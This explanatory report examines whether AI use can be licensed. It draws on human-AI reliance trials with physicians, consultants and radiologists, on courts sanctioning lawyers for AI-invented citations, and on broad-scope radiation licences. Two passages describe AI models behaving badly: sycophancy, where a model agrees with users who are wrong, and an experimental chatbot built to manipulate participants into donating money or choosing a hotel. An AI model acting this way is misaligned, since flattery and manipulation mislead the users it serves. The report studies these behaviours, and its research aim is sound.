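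But a need that all users share may not be met by a single skill. Drivers use the same pedals and steering wheel on every trip, and a driver who takes a bend too fast finds out within a second. A claims handler who trusts a wrong answer may never find out it was wrong. Knowledge of flood policies could have warned her, but it wouldn't help the translator. "Using AI well" could be one skill, like driving, or a name for many separate skills, like "using a pen well".

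### Are some people better at working with AI?

The best evidence for a distinct skill comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed 11,008 answers by 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants worked first alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Alone, they answered 55.5% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o raised their accuracy by about 24 percentage points and Llama by about 16, although Llama got only 39% right by itself.

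Riedl and Weidmann then estimated each person's ability to work alone and ability to work with AI, adjusting for question difficulty. A model with two separate abilities fitted the data clearly better than a model with one. The correlation between the two was 0.34, so people who did well alone tended only weakly to do well with AI. Among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, the correlation was 0.64, so the abilities may be more closely related than the main figure suggests. Even in that group, at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI could not be predicted from solo ability.

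To find out what good users do differently, the researchers also had language models score each person's prompts for signs of "theory of mind", the capacity to work out what someone else knows and intends. For example, a user might give the model information it couldn't have had, or ask about a step it seemed to have misunderstood. People with higher scores did better with AI but not detectably better alone. This doesn't prove that thinking about the model's knowledge causes better results, since a clear prompt may get a better answer whatever the user was thinking.

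People who worked well with AI on questions it could solve alone also tended to work well with it on questions it couldn't, which is somewhat encouraging for the driving-licence argument. But a general licence would also need skill to carry over between subjects and between models. The study can't show whether someone who works well with GPT-4o on physics would also work well with it on moral questions, or with another model on physics, because each participant answered questions in only one subject and used only one model.

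A licence is also a decision about one person, but Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individuals, because a few questions can't rank anyone precisely. Human examiners might struggle to grade the skill by reading prompts, too. When people scored a sample of the conversations for theory of mind, the reliability of a single rater was 0.13, where 1 is perfect. Airline instructors have far more guidance and still disagree when they grade pilots' general competencies.

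### What a test would have to measure

Part of the skill is knowing when not to use the model. Someone who has watched an assistant explain a difficult court ruling may reasonably assume that it can count the exclusions in a policy, and be wrong. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people seeing what a model got right or wrong and predicting where else it would succeed. The predictions followed consistent patterns, but the models' performance often didn't fit those patterns. As a result, when the stakes were high, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it.

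GPT-4 is long outdated, and newer models fail less often, but their failures can still be hard to predict. In the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues described performance as "jagged", with leading systems answering expert-level science questions but struggling to count objects in a picture.

Existing tests of AI literacy rarely measure this kind of judgement. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) note in *Train Yourself as an LLM* that researchers typically evaluate literacy courses only by asking people how literate they feel. An overconfident employee would score well on such a test, and a good course might lower her score by showing her how much she did not know.

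A better test would measure what researchers call appropriate reliance, which means accepting the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The candidate answers a question, sees the model's answer, and then answers again. The examiner calculates two rates:

- Of the cases where the candidate was wrong and the model was right, how often did she switch to the right answer?
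- Of the cases where she was right and the model was wrong, how often did she keep her own answer?

Both rates are necessary because someone who always follows the model scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. A single accuracy score can make a habitual follower look competent when the model is good. Riedl and Weidmann found signs of this when they reanalysed an older experiment in which an AI gave advice that participants couldn't discuss with it. People differed nearly as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement, so their accuracy would probably change with the AI's error rate.

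Researchers haven't agreed on a standard version of such a test. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found that their definitions and measures varied. Twenty of the studies used novices, who may behave differently from professionals working in their own field. Nobody knows whether passing a test on saved answers would predict how well the broker's claims handlers use the assistant for other work.

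### Three trials in Lahore

The most relevant experiments on trained users come from medicine. A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, ran three randomised trials with physicians in Pakistan who had already taken a course on language models. The physicians worked through up to six written cases, and experts scored their diagnostic reasoning.

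The earliest trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, compared physicians who could use GPT-4o with physicians who had only conventional resources. Among the 58 who completed it, those with the model scored 71.4% on average and those without it 42.6%, a difference of 27.5 points after statistical adjustment. According to LUMS, everyone had received 20 hours of training, including how to recognise the model's mistakes.

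GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it, so on average the physicians made its answers worse. But they outperformed it in 31% of cases, which Qazi said involved warning signs and contextual details that the model seemed to have missed. An ideal user would recognise such cases and otherwise mostly keep the model's answer, which is harder than being generally trusting or sceptical.

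The next trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, included 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on the abilities of language models, prompting and how to evaluate output critically. Each could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, but for half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The physicians given the original recommendations scored 84.9% and those given the altered ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.

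That average covers both the flawed cases and the sound ones. If every physician completed all six cases, it works out like this:

average loss = (3 × loss per flawed case + 3 × loss per sound case) ÷ 6

If the errors had no effect on the three sound cases, the loss per flawed case was about 28 points (14 × 2). Doubling the confidence interval for the average, 8.3 to 19.7 points, gives a range of about 17 to 39. If the planted errors also made physicians suspicious enough to lose 4 points on each sound case, the loss per flawed case would be 24. The loss may also have been concentrated among some physicians, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

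The trial's authors attribute the loss to automation bias, but some of it may come from the lack of good advice. The comparison group received correct advice, and no group worked without advice. A physician who spotted a planted error, ignored the model and solved the case alone would still have lacked the help the comparison group had. In the earlier trial, access to the model raised scores by 27.5 points, almost exactly the inferred loss on the flawed cases. The match may be a coincidence, because the cases and the way physicians consulted the model may have differed, but it means physicians could have caught most of the errors and still produced a similar result.

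There is better evidence that wrong AI advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below its level without AI.

The third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tried to reduce the damage without more teaching. The researchers gave 72 trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to show them roughly how far to trust it. The second was a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light, which the researchers calculated by averaging the judgements of three language models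 from different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

The cues could appeal to a deployer because software can show them to every user on every case, including those who have forgotten the course. But they work only if the other models detect the mistake. Errors that researchers plant in one model's output may be easier for other models to detect than errors the models share, for example because they were trained on the same outdated textbook. For shared errors, the traffic light would be green, and physicians might check less carefully than they would without it.

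### Why these trials don't measure training

Everyone in the Lahore trials had been trained. The third trial required at least ten hours of structured training on ChatGPT or a similar model, according to DecenTrialz, a clinical trial listing. The trials therefore measured the effects of having a model, receiving bad advice and seeing cues only among trained physicians. Sánchez (2026) makes this point in *Augmentation or erosion?* about the trial with planted errors. That trial shows that training didn't fully protect these physicians, but untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or more. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to assign physicians at random to a course or no course and then give both groups the same mixture of good and bad advice.

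An American trial allows a tentative version of the missing comparison. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians up to six cases in late 2023, without a training course. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. On this comparison, a language model seems to have added 2 points to the scores of untrained physicians and 27.5 to those of trained ones. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* similarly suggests, based on recent work, that the benefits may be stronger when AI comes with literacy training.

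The comparison is weak because the physicians started from such different levels. Without a model, the Americans scored 74% and the Pakistanis 42.6%, so the Pakistanis had much more to gain. But that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the Pakistanis also closed more of the gap between their unaided scores and the model's. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided Americans, and the Americans who used it closed only about an eighth of that gap. In Lahore the gap was about 39 points, and the physicians who used the model closed about 70% of it.

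Training may have contributed to that difference. But physicians who find a case difficult may also accept more of the model's advice, which raises their scores when the advice is good, even if they have no special skill in using the model. The trials also used different models and time limits. The American result may not be typical, either. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a second trial, in which 92 physicians made treatment decisions with or without GPT-4. NEJM Clinician reports that those with GPT-4 did significantly better.

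### Trials that varied the training

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly assigned consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short introduction to prompting. On tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, both groups with GPT-4 did much better than the group without it, and the introduction helped slightly.

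The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. Consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, and the spreadsheet figures would mislead them unless they also read the interview notes carefully. About 84% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the introduction. The gap between the last two groups could be chance, but the introduction clearly didn't make consultants more accurate. It taught them to get more out of the model, which is useful when the model is right but may make them more confident when it is wrong. Many corporate AI courses have the same emphasis.

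Teaching people about a specific failure might work better. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested this for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Sixty people with little chatbot experience ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving an imagined emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final ranking. They did this twice before training and twice after. Everyone watched a video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general prompting techniques, while the other learned to remove their own assumptions from prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence.

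The sycophancy training didn't make the final rankings significantly more accurate or reduce how often the model repeated items that users had wrongly included. It did make the model much less likely to put those items in exactly the same positions as the user had. This may partly be a return to normal, because on a related measure the model had agreed more with this group's wrong choices before the training. Both groups received some training, so the trial mainly compares two courses. But accuracy didn't noticeably improve after training in either group, so neither course looks very effective.

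The most positive result comes from Fan and colleagues, whose comparison group received something closer to no training. About half of the 274 participants watched a video on the history of AI. The others played a game in which they acted as a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated sample answers, chose the response that people would rate more highly, and learned how a model can become biased or persuasive. All the participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

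The game reduced the chatbot's odds of success by 42%. For example, if half the people in the video group gave in, about 37% of those who played the game would. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, so a general loss of trust probably doesn't explain the difference. But the estimate is imprecise, and the chatbot's success also fell when it was raising money for Save the Children. Resisting a sales pitch shortly after a lesson about persuasion is also quite different from finding an invented exclusion in a flood policy three months later.

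These experiments suggest that short courses can change how people behave with AI, but they don't show that a course makes people better at catching the AI's errors. Other attempts to improve how people rely on AI have also had mixed results. Among the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions such as explanations of the AI's advice had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six.

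### Does knowing the subject help?

Experience in the field seems to offer more protection than any of these courses. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
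|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well, so an examiner who tested them with a reliable system would have concluded that experience hardly matters. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but they still got most of the mammograms wrong. Dratsch and colleagues included far more wrong suggestions than a real screening system would make, so their results show that experts can be misled but don't measure how often this happens at work.

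Checking sources doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians, nearly all fully qualified, an assistant that cited medical literature. The physicians answered each question alone, read the assistant's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the assistant's correct answer in 64.3% of cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own correct answer in 64.6% of cases where the assistant was wrong.

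The second figure combines two very different results. When physicians thought that none of the sources supported the assistant's wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in only 2 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they gave it up in 15 of 23. These numbers are small, and a physician who was already half persuaded may have read the sources more generously. Still, the physicians had followed the advice of most AI courses and looked at the evidence instead of taking the answer on trust. A user also has to judge whether a real source supports a plausible claim, and that depends mostly on knowing the subject.

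The order of work may matter too. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians were more likely to defer to an AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. A deployer could require staff to write down their own view first, at least for important decisions. But this would use up much of the time the assistant saves, and the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study still gave up correct answers after answering first.

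Users can also miss things that the AI leaves out. In a small eye-tracking study described by Sánchez, ten British breast-screening readers examined scans with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. A claims handler who verifies every sentence of the assistant's letter could similarly overlook the clause it left out.

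Some of this may have little to do with AI. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same incorrect advice misled physicians about as much when they believed it came from a human expert. If the problem is how people take advice, lessons on how language models work may leave much of it unaddressed. Professionals in any field could learn to question advice, which leaves some room for a general skill, but they would still need knowledge of their own field to judge the answer.

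The results fit a general licence, like a driving licence, less well than a licence for a particular occupation, like a medical one. An examiner could test everyone at the broker on basic points, such as the fact that fluent answers can be false. But a test of whether someone catches errors would have to use material from their own job, and the examiner could infer little about the claims handler from the recruiter's result.

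### How quickly the skill goes out of date

Most of these studies tested models that are now old. Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, and Riedl and Weidmann's paper of November 2026 uses GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Developers release new models faster than researchers can recruit people, test them and publish, so a course that waits for evidence about the current model will always teach an older one.

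Lessons about what a model can't do go out of date fastest. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and later models have gone well beyond that. A programmer who had learned to hand over only ten-minute tasks would soon have been missing much of the tool's value. Prompting tricks can go out of date just as quickly if a new model works well without them.

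Other lessons should last longer, such as opening the cited source and reading the policy before accepting a summary of it. Better models make these habits harder to keep. If the assistant makes a serious mistake in one letter in 50, a claims handler who checks 20 letters a day will find one every two or three days. If a new version makes one in 1,000, she will find one about every ten weeks, and by then she may have stopped looking. Airport X-ray systems deal with a similar problem by occasionally inserting fake images of weapons into the scans that screeners check. The broker could plant known errors in the same way, as long as it removed them before the letters went out.

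Knowledge of the subject may fade as well. Sánchez reports on four Polish endoscopy centres where doctors had begun to use AI to find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The share of procedures without AI in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes over those months could explain the drop, and nobody knows whether it lasted. But if relying on AI does weaken the expertise people need to check it, a retest would have to include some work without AI.

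## Do professional duties of competence work when lawyers use chatbots?

Lawyers have a duty of competence that lists no uses of AI. They hold a licence, and whoever signs a document is responsible for it, whether the draft came from a trainee, a search engine or a chatbot. Like a doctor's licence, which covers off-label uses without naming them, the duty is defined by the profession, not the tool. Courts publish their decisions, so there is a long record of what happens when lawyers fail to meet the duty.

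### What the duty requires

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct, which most US states have adopted in some form. Rule 1.1 requires lawyers to have the legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the client's case. In Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee applied this and other rules to generative AI. The committee said lawyers must have, and keep up to date, a reasonable understanding of what their particular tool can and can't do, but they don't have to become AI experts.

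In a passage quoted by Vaquill, a legal data company, the committee wrote that how much checking is enough "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". For example, a lawyer who wants an AI summary of a large set of contracts may not have to read them all if she has tested the tool on a smaller batch and found it accurate. Because the lawyer has to work out how much checking each task needs, the committee didn't have to predict the tasks. The drawback is that she may not find out she checked too little until a judge tells her.

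The English High Court was more specific in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a trainee barrister representing a homeless man cited five cases that didn't exist. She denied using AI, and the court never established where the cases came from. In the other, an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank, a solicitor relied on legal research his client had done partly with AI. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that didn't exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the papers.

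The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them. The same applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. The court didn't think users could reduce the danger much by telling the tool not to answer when it is unsure, as a tax tribunal had suggested.

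The court also said that heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms must take practical steps to make sure everyone understands and follows these duties, and that judges in later cases can ask whether they did. Opinion 512 similarly tells managers to set clear policies on AI. So although lawyers are licensed individually, their firms also have something like a duty to train them.

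Newer rules and proposals mostly reinforce lawyers' responsibility for what they sign. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Florida has changed its court rules to require that filings include verification that the cited authorities exist and are accurately cited. In England, the Civil Justice Council's *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) proposes that most documents need no AI declaration if they name the lawyer taking professional responsibility for them.

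The Council would make an exception for witness statements. Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* reports that lawyers would have to declare that they hadn't used AI to prepare statements for trial. This makes sense because a lawyer can look up a court ruling but can't look up what a witness remembers. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes an incident that searching a database of judgments would not have exposed, in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement possible.

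### The record of invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has kept a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations since April 2025. A case typically gets in as follows:

1. An opponent, a judge or a member of the court's staff notices something wrong in a document.
2. The court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference, and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material.
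3. Charlotin learns of the decision through a referral, a targeted search or automated extraction.

He makes some exceptions for decisions in which AI use was only alleged. If a lawyer withdraws an invented case before the judge comments on it, or the parties settle first, it usually won't appear.

The software developer Willison (2025) put the total at 116 cases in May 2025. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* put it at 1,455 in May 2026, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put it at 2,334 in late November 2026. Some of this growth came from Charlotin finding older decisions.

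The quarterly totals for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter, but recent quarters are probably incomplete. If cases are assigned to quarters by decision date, 1,406 of the cases in the November total were decided before April. That would leave only 49 of the 1,455 cases listed on 17 May for the second quarter, whose total later rose to 435. The autumn figures may rise in the same way.

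Most of the people in the database had no lawyer. Vaquill counted the American entries on 12 October 2026 and found 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers, or about 39% of the 1,492 total. Only the lawyers' cases bear on a professional duty of competence, and they have increased quickly:

| Year of decision | US entries involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
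| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

About a fifth of the 587 entries record a professional sanction. Among the 158 entries that list a sum, the median is $3,000, counting both fines and awards of the other side's legal fees. The largest is $110,204, in an Oregon case where the court found it was a cover-up to delete the invented cases but keep the statements of law they were meant to support.

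Punishments vary widely even for similar mistakes. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice, but still won part of his motion. The federal appeals court for the western United States fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. According to an ABA Journal article quoted by Currier, a Mississippi judge removed the lawyers on both sides of a dispute because both had filed briefs with AI errors.

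Lawyers who admit their mistakes tend to receive lighter sanctions. In one case Vaquill describes, the court wrote that it would probably have imposed lesser sanctions if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In the two *Ayinde* cases, the High Court referred the barrister and both solicitors to their regulators but started no contempt proceedings. It warned that this leniency towards a very junior barrister was not a precedent.

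### Why the count can't show whether the duty fails

The number of recorded cases depends on three things:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a hallucination × share of those that reach the database

Nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents lawyers file, what share of them contain an invented case, or what share of those reach the database. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 such documents in one year, 2% contain an invented case, and half of those reach the database. The database would record ten documents. If lawyers file 4,000 the next year, only 1% contain an invented case, and half of those are again recorded, the count doubles to 20 even though the error rate has halved.

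AI use at law firms has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students on placements at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares about 955 American entries with 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, a rate of one in about 41,000. But this rate counts only the mistakes that somebody caught, and it includes cases in which nobody used AI, so it is weak evidence of how often lawyers who use AI make mistakes.

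The share of mistakes that reaches the database also depends on the kind of mistake. Anyone can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but a real case cited for something it doesn't support is harder to catch. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that such a citation passes an automated check and may survive a quick skim, because the case often comes from a related area of law. If the AI missed the client's best argument, checking the brief's citations won't reveal the omission.

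Mistakes may be moving in that direction. In February, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Charlotin attributes the falling number of cases largely to better models and tools. If he is right, lawyers may be no more careful than before, and a growing share of their remaining mistakes may be ones courts rarely notice.

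Courts don't catch every fake citation. Belanger (2025) reports in *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* that a Georgia judge ruled for a party that had apparently cited fake cases. An appeals court overturned the order.

### Does the duty deter?

The argument for the duty is that it worked from the start, without amendment. In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, a New York judge in *Mata v. Avianca* fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. He needed no law about chatbots because lawyers already had a duty to check what they filed.

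The duty also covers tools that a rule about chatbots might have missed. Some American lawyers got false citations from research products made for lawyers, which hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers in one study cited by UNC Law Library. In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an invented case that came from an AI answer to an ordinary internet search, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). A rule for "AI users" could easily have left her out, but she was still responsible for checking the case.

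Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers, so 587 entries in four years is a small number even if many more mistakes went unnoticed. The duty worked for lawyers who read about *Mata* and started checking their citations, but they don't appear in any database.

The argument that these duties don't work is that many lawyers made the same mistake after *Mata* became famous. Willison had hoped in 2023 that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against it. Some have repeated it after a court caught them. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised that it wouldn't happen again and cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for an American campaign group filed a corrected brief that contained more fake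 cases.

These people must have known the risk by then. So did the lawyer described in Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, who headed his firm's AI subcommittee and would presumably have passed any written test of AI literacy. The firm had rules for using AI and had trained over 200 of its staff. When he learned that some of his quotations didn't exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. The court fined him $2,500 and didn't penalize the firm.

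The High Court likewise concluded in *Ayinde* that publishing guidance was "insufficient" on its own. English regulators and the barristers' professional body had been warning about invented cases since 2023.

The penalties may also be too small. Suppose checking a brief takes two hours that a lawyer could bill at $300 each, and skipping the check carries a one in 100 chance of a $3,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $30, while the time saved is worth $600. A lawyer who thought only about money would skip the check unless being caught also cost him at least $57,000 in lost reputation and business. It might, but an overworked lawyer facing a deadline is unlikely to do this calculation.

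The duty seems better at dealing with mistakes once someone has found them than at making lawyers check for them. Courts can strike out the false material, order compensation for the other side and punish the person responsible. It is unclear whether fear of these consequences makes most lawyers careful, and finding out would take a random audit of filings. Repeat offenders show that the deterrent sometimes fails, but some lawyers would reoffend even under a strong deterrent.

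### Who else has an opponent?

The false citations in *Ayinde* came to light when the council's solicitor tried to look up the cases cited for the homeless man and couldn't find five of them. One citation number belonged to a real case about a charity's business rates. The solicitor asked for copies, got none, hired a barrister to search as well, and then asked the court to make the other side pay for the wasted work. The judge ordered the homeless man's barrister and the law centre that had hired her to pay £2,000 each.

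This depended on a barrister who had signed the document, an opponent with both the skill and a reason to check it, and a public record to check it against. A judge was also available to impose a penalty. Few other deployers work under all of these conditions:

| Work | Who answers for it | Who might catch a mistake | What they can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing | The lawyer who signs | The opposing lawyer, the judge | Published laws and judgments |
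| Scientific paper | The named authors | Reviewers, who gain little by checking references | Published research |
| Diagnosis | The doctor | The patient, who usually lacks the knowledge | Test results, and how the illness develops |
| Letter refusing a flood claim | The firm, and perhaps the claims handler | The policyholder, who may not understand the policy | The policy |
| Shortlist of job applicants | The employer | Rejected applicants, who never see the ranking | Usually nothing they can see |

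Scientific publishing is the closest comparison to litigation without an opponent, since authors put their names on papers and anyone can look up a reference. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that authors cited 146,932 nonexistent works in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. This figure isn't comparable with Charlotin's, because Yin searched for the errors directly while Charlotin counts those that courts wrote about. But it suggests that a signature and a public record do little to stop false citations if nobody has a reason to check them.

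Lawyers lose these advantages outside the courtroom. The same licence and duty cover contracts and letters of advice, but often no opponent checks the lawyer's reasoning and no judge reads it. An AI-drafted clause that fails to protect the client may cause no trouble for ten years. The record of invented citations is therefore evidence about litigation, where mistakes are unusually easy to find.

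The insurance broker could recreate some of these conditions for its claims handlers. It could require every letter refusing a claim to include the handler's name and the text of the clause she relied on, with its number so that the policyholder can find it in his own copy. The letter could also include instructions for appealing to someone outside the firm, such as an insurance ombudsman in countries that have one. An exclusion that the assistant had made up would then be fairly easy to catch, but the policyholder would find it much harder to challenge a real exclusion that doesn't apply to burst pipes, just as a court finds it harder to catch a lawyer citing a real case for the wrong point.

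## Can deployers be made to approve each use as it arises?

A regulator that can't list a model's uses can still require each deployer to review every new use before it begins and decide whether to allow it and who may carry it out. The regulator then mainly checks whether the deployer has a sound procedure and follows it. American universities, hospitals and companies have handled radioactive material under similar rules since at least 1968.

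### Licences for experiments nobody has planned yet

A university can't predict which radioactive substances its researchers will want in three years. Under an ordinary licence, it would generally have to send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) details of each proposed user's training and the equipment for each use. An applicant for a "broad scope" licence instead submits its internal process and criteria for approving users and uses (Frazier, Kern and colleagues, 2017, *Consolidated Guidance About Materials Licenses*).

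eCFR's *Specific Domestic Licenses of Broad Scope for Byproduct Material* sets out three types. The table uses carbon-14, a common research material, to show how much each type allows if the licensee holds nothing else. A curie is a unit of radioactivity.

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves each use | A radiation safety committee | A radiation safety officer | No particular person, though management must ensure safety |
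| Who may use the material or supervise its use | People the committee has approved | People the officer has approved | People with a science or engineering degree, or the equivalent, and at least 40 hours of radiation training |
| Carbon-14 limit | Whatever the licence specifies | 100 curies | 1 curie |

Type C relies on a conventional competence requirement. Its fixed syllabus covers hazards and measurement rather than particular experiments. The NRC accepts this general training by itself only for small quantities. For larger quantities, someone must also review the specific use.

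That review covers the facilities and equipment, the user's training and experience, and the procedures for handling the material. The committee therefore judges competence for a use that somebody has already described, which largely avoids the objection that nobody can write a competence test for unknown uses.

A broad licence still has limits. The applicant must describe its purposes in general terms, and Frazier and colleagues say it must amend the licence to add a new one. Licensees need separate authorisation to release the material into the environment for tracer studies or to add it to food, drugs or cosmetics. The NRC doesn't normally give a broad licence to a newcomer, and applicants typically have a good record and several years' experience with an ordinary licence.

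Types B and C also limit the total amount of material. The licensee divides the quantity of each substance by its limit, and the results may not add up to more than 1. Under type B, 50 curies of carbon-14 (limit 100) and 0.04 curies of caesium-137 (limit 0.1) give 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, which is allowed. Adding 0.002 curies of polonium-210 (limit 0.01) would bring the total to 1.1 and break the rule. AI has no counterpart to this calculation or to the drone risk scores.

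### What inspectors have found

According to *Broad Scope License Inspections*, from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS), the state "turns over some of its regulatory authority" to the committee. State inspectors visit universities and research companies every three years and hospitals every two. They read the committee's minutes and its lists of approved users and protocols. They also interview laboratory workers, take their own measurements and watch the safety staff audit users.

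Inspectors can detect a careless committee from its paperwork. The NRC's *Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty* describes a 1991 inspection of the University of Puerto Rico, which had approved new researchers on three dates without evidence of the 40 hours of training its own procedures required. The university replied that most of its users had worked on campus for over ten years and had taken courses, but that nobody had issued certificates. Its committee had also twice gone more than three months without meeting. The NRC fined the university $5,830 for 14 violations, which also included poor records of radiation surveys.

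A much worse failure occurred at the veterans' hospital in Philadelphia, which had a broad-scope permit and treated prostate cancer by implanting radioactive seeds. NRC (2009) reported 92 errors in 116 treatments since 2002. In 57 cases the prostate received less than 80% of the prescribed dose, and in the other 35, tissue outside the prostate received far too much. The NRC later raised the count to 97 and proposed a penalty of $227,500.

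The implants were a known and authorised use, so the failure came after approval. In a 2003 operation, 40 of 74 seeds went into the patient's bladder. The physician revised the written treatment order to show the number of seeds actually implanted, and the NRC concluded that no reportable error had occurred. A similar case followed in 2005. A later review counted both operations as errors. The NRC listed weak oversight by the safety officer and committee among the contributing factors, along with poor procedures, supervision and training.

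Enforcement can also be slow. According to NRC's *International Isotopes, Inc* (2025), the first inspection of that Idaho company was in February 2023, but the regulator didn't issue an order until September 2025. The order addressed seven apparent violations, which concerned the management of the company's broad licence, among other things. The company agreed to make its safety committee more effective (NRC, 2025).

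These cases show that a regulator has to do more than approve the procedure. Establishing that broad licences are less safe than ordinary ones would require comparing their accident rates.

### The nearest equivalents for AI

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. To be certified, an organisation must assess how its AI systems could affect people and set up processes for using them responsibly. It must also work out what competence its people need, make sure they have it through education, training or experience, and keep evidence that they do. The standard doesn't prescribe a syllabus. Certification is voluntary, and the organisation chooses what it covers, so an insurer could certify its claims department and leave out recruitment.

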